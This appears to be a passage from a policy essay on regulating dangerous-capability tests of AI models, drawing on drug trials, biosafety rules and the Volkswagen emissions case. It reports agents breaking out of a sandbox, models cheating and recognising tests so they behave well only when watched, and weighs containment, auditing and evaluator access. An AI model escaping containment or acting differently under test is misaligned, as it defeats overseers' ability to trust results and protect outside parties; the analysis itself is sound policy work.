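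The objection that risks can spread across borders remains. An agent that escapes a sandbox can attack a company in any country, and strict rules in one country would achieve less if developers could run their tests somewhere more permissive. Carpenter and Ezell found some encouragement in the history of drug regulation, where Europe's looser rules moved towards the stricter American ones.

Secrecy is a bigger problem for dangerous-capability tests than for products. A drug trial is hard to hide because it needs patients, doctors and hospitals, and a company has to put a product on the market to earn money from it. But a developer can run a dangerous test on its own computers without anyone outside knowing. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators could detect the training of a large model from the computing power it uses, but most tests use far less. A regulator would have to require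 developers to register their tests, and rely on inspections and protected whistleblowers to find unregistered ones.

The 85 promised studies also suggest that a regulator loses much of its influence once it has given permission. Permission for a dangerous test should therefore last only a short time, and the regulator should refuse to permit another test until the tester has reported on the previous one.

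### A model that looks for a way round the rules

One argument against the comparison is that bacteria can evolve resistance to a drug but cannot study the laboratory and plan an escape, as an AI system might. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that rules modelled on those for nuclear plants, aircraft and medicines assume that regulators can specify and contain the risks in advance, an assumption that fits adaptive systems poorly. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models are cheating more and learning to recognise tests. He expects better sandboxes and monitoring to help, but doubts that they can contain something much smarter than the people who built the sandbox.

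Test results are harder to trust when a model detects the test, since it may behave well only because it is being tested. Regulators faced the same problem with Volkswagen, which admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted. Researchers at West Virginia University had measured the cars on the road and found that one emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Europe has since added road tests to its laboratory tests.

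Volkswagen's engineers cheated on purpose, whereas a model may learn in training to behave differently when tested, without anyone intending it. In principle, both can be caught by comparing behaviour in the test with behaviour elsewhere. But while a car can be tested on the road, a model's hacking ability cannot safely be tested on the real internet, where a failure would hurt people. Testers have to rely on realistic simulations and records of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

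The argument from adaptation is a good reason to distrust fixed barriers and to be slow to relax conditions after a period of good behaviour. It has much less force against rules for people, such as who may stop a test, what they must report and who pays for the damage. Of the four organisations that disclosed incidents in July and August 2026, only OpenAI had agents that broke out of a closed sandbox, and even in that case staff let the run continue after a warning. Ordinary rules might well have helped in all four cases, but they will be less reassuring as models get better at defeating correctly set up barriers.

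### Outsiders who never agreed to take part

Volunteers in a drug trial choose to take part, a choice Hugging Face did not have. The trial can enrol them only after an ethics review, which the Ada Lovelace Institute points out is not required for most AI research.

The other regimes also put some people at risk without their consent. Farmers around Pirbright never agreed to the risk of foot-and-mouth disease from its laboratories. When researchers cannot get consent from everyone at risk, regulators can require other protections. Under the NIH Guidelines, a laboratory's biosafety committee must include at least two outsiders who represent the surrounding community. For emergency trials on patients who cannot consent, the FDA requires researchers to consult the community and publish their plans beforehand. The patients must also stand to benefit directly. A company that an AI agent attacks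 during a test gets no direct benefit from it, so the company should have protections at least as strong as these, but its current protections are much weaker.

The institute suggests several ways to give the public a voice, from consultations to citizens' juries. For hacking tests, it would be more useful to hear from the people who run the systems agents are likely to reach, such as code-hosting sites and public software registries. They know what an attack could break and could prepare for one, but they could not consent on behalf of everyone else on the internet.

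Testers could sometimes get real consent. Many companies already run bug bounties, inviting strangers to attack certain systems and paying them for flaws they find. If a test needed a real target, the tester could make a similar agreement with one company and block access to everything else. That company's customers and suppliers might still be at risk, so the agreement would have to exclude any system that held their data.

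### Developers that test their own models

In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, the virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026) retells the 2026 incidents as a satire about rival virus laboratories that boast about their leaks and regulate themselves. She contrasts AI developers with real virologists, who answer to institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules. Her claim that virologists put safety first in everything they do is too generous, given their accident record, but she is right that AI developers have had much more freedom to set their own rules. Csernatoni (2026), in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, likewise writes that the companies have considerable power to define both the risks and the terms on which others examine them.

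Competition makes this worse. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a new model. They often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. Developers give this access voluntarily, so, as Chan put it, "you have to stay on their good side".

Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, gave a more worrying example. A client wanted a harder hacking test based on serious unpublished flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. When Canal raised the problem, one leading developer replied that its model could simply use the open internet to find new flaws. This would have saved money by removing the containment, though the story is one person's account of an unnamed company.

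Drug companies also test their own products and compete fiercely. They have the same interest in good results, but drug law gives them less room to act on it. The FDA sees the plan for a trial before it starts, can demand the data and can refuse to let the company sell the drug. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies earn most from their newest products, so they want to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one. AI developers also depend on a steady supply of new products, so a regulator that could block a test or a release would have similar influence over them.

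*Safe before sale* reports that assessments by companies themselves, or by auditors they hire, have consistently been worse than those by accredited third parties or governments. Much of the research it cites concerns financial accounts. Stronger evidence comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change this for about half of 473 factories. The regulator assigned these factories auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories reduced their pollution.

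Pollution is easier to measure than the security of a sandbox, but the auditors' incentive is the same, because the companies in the White House accord will hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did before the trial. A government could copy the experiment by charging developers a fee and assigning the auditors itself.

Handing the job to a public agency would not guarantee independence. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, about a quarter of the FDA's advisory committee members had conflicts of interest, although the article it cites dates from 2008. The consultancy McKinsey also advised the FDA on opioid policy while opioid makers were paying it to help sell their drugs.

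### Whether strict rules would shut out independent testers

If secure testing is expensive, developers may be the only ones who can afford it. Containment would improve, but fewer outsiders could check the developers' results. The institute raises the same concern about drugs, because a full set of trials can cost tens of millions of dollars.

Europe's experience suggests that the concern is realistic. The EU tightened its rules for drug trials with a directive in 2001. In 2012 the European Commission reported that the directive had almost doubled administrative costs for non-commercial sponsors, such as universities. Applications to run trials fell from more than 5,000 in 2007 to about 3,800 in 2011, although the Commission attributed only part of the decline to the directive. The EU has since replaced the directive with a regulation that is less strict about low-risk trials.

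Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose to widen outsiders' access while adding safeguards. They note that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their scheme has three levels:

| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
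| AL1 | The model's outputs and minimal information about it | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | A limited view of the model's internal workings and substantial information | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Full access, including the means to retrain the model, and comprehensive information | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the test |

Evaluators with deeper access should miss fewer dangerous abilities, but they could also leak secrets or misuse the model. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks with precautions common in other industries, such as accounts that expire, limited permissions and records of what each evaluator does.

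With support from Google, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* and reached similar conclusions. They found that developers restrict access for fear of leaks, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. They recommend matching security controls to the type of access.

Both proposals predate the summer's incidents and focus on protecting the model from the evaluator. Hurel and colleagues list seven risk categories, none of which is an agent attacking somebody outside the test. Some precautions, such as expiring accounts, would help with both problems. But outside evaluators often need the version of a model that is hardest to contain safely. SecureBio, for example, asks developers for models without safety filters or safety training. An evaluator that runs such a model as an agent also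 needs a secure environment for it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests lighter requirements for smaller companies with fewer users. That may be sensible for product approval, but containment requirements should depend on the test rather than the size of the evaluator, because an agent can do as much damage from a small evaluator's computers as from a large one's.

Public funding could cover much of the cost of the more dangerous tests. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) calls for public, standardised testing tools where developers work. Taylor set up CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, and now runs an AI company. Governments could also fund a shared secure environment through a fee on developers, and approved evaluators would use it for free. However, one mistake there could affect every evaluator's tests, as the fault at Irregular affected several developers.

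Strict conditions might also lead developers to run fewer tests themselves. Drug companies accept the rules for trials because they cannot sell a drug without the results. The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate the most capable models, but US federal law has no general requirement to test for dangerous abilities. If Congress regulated dangerous tests without requiring developers to run them, developers could comply most easily by testing less.
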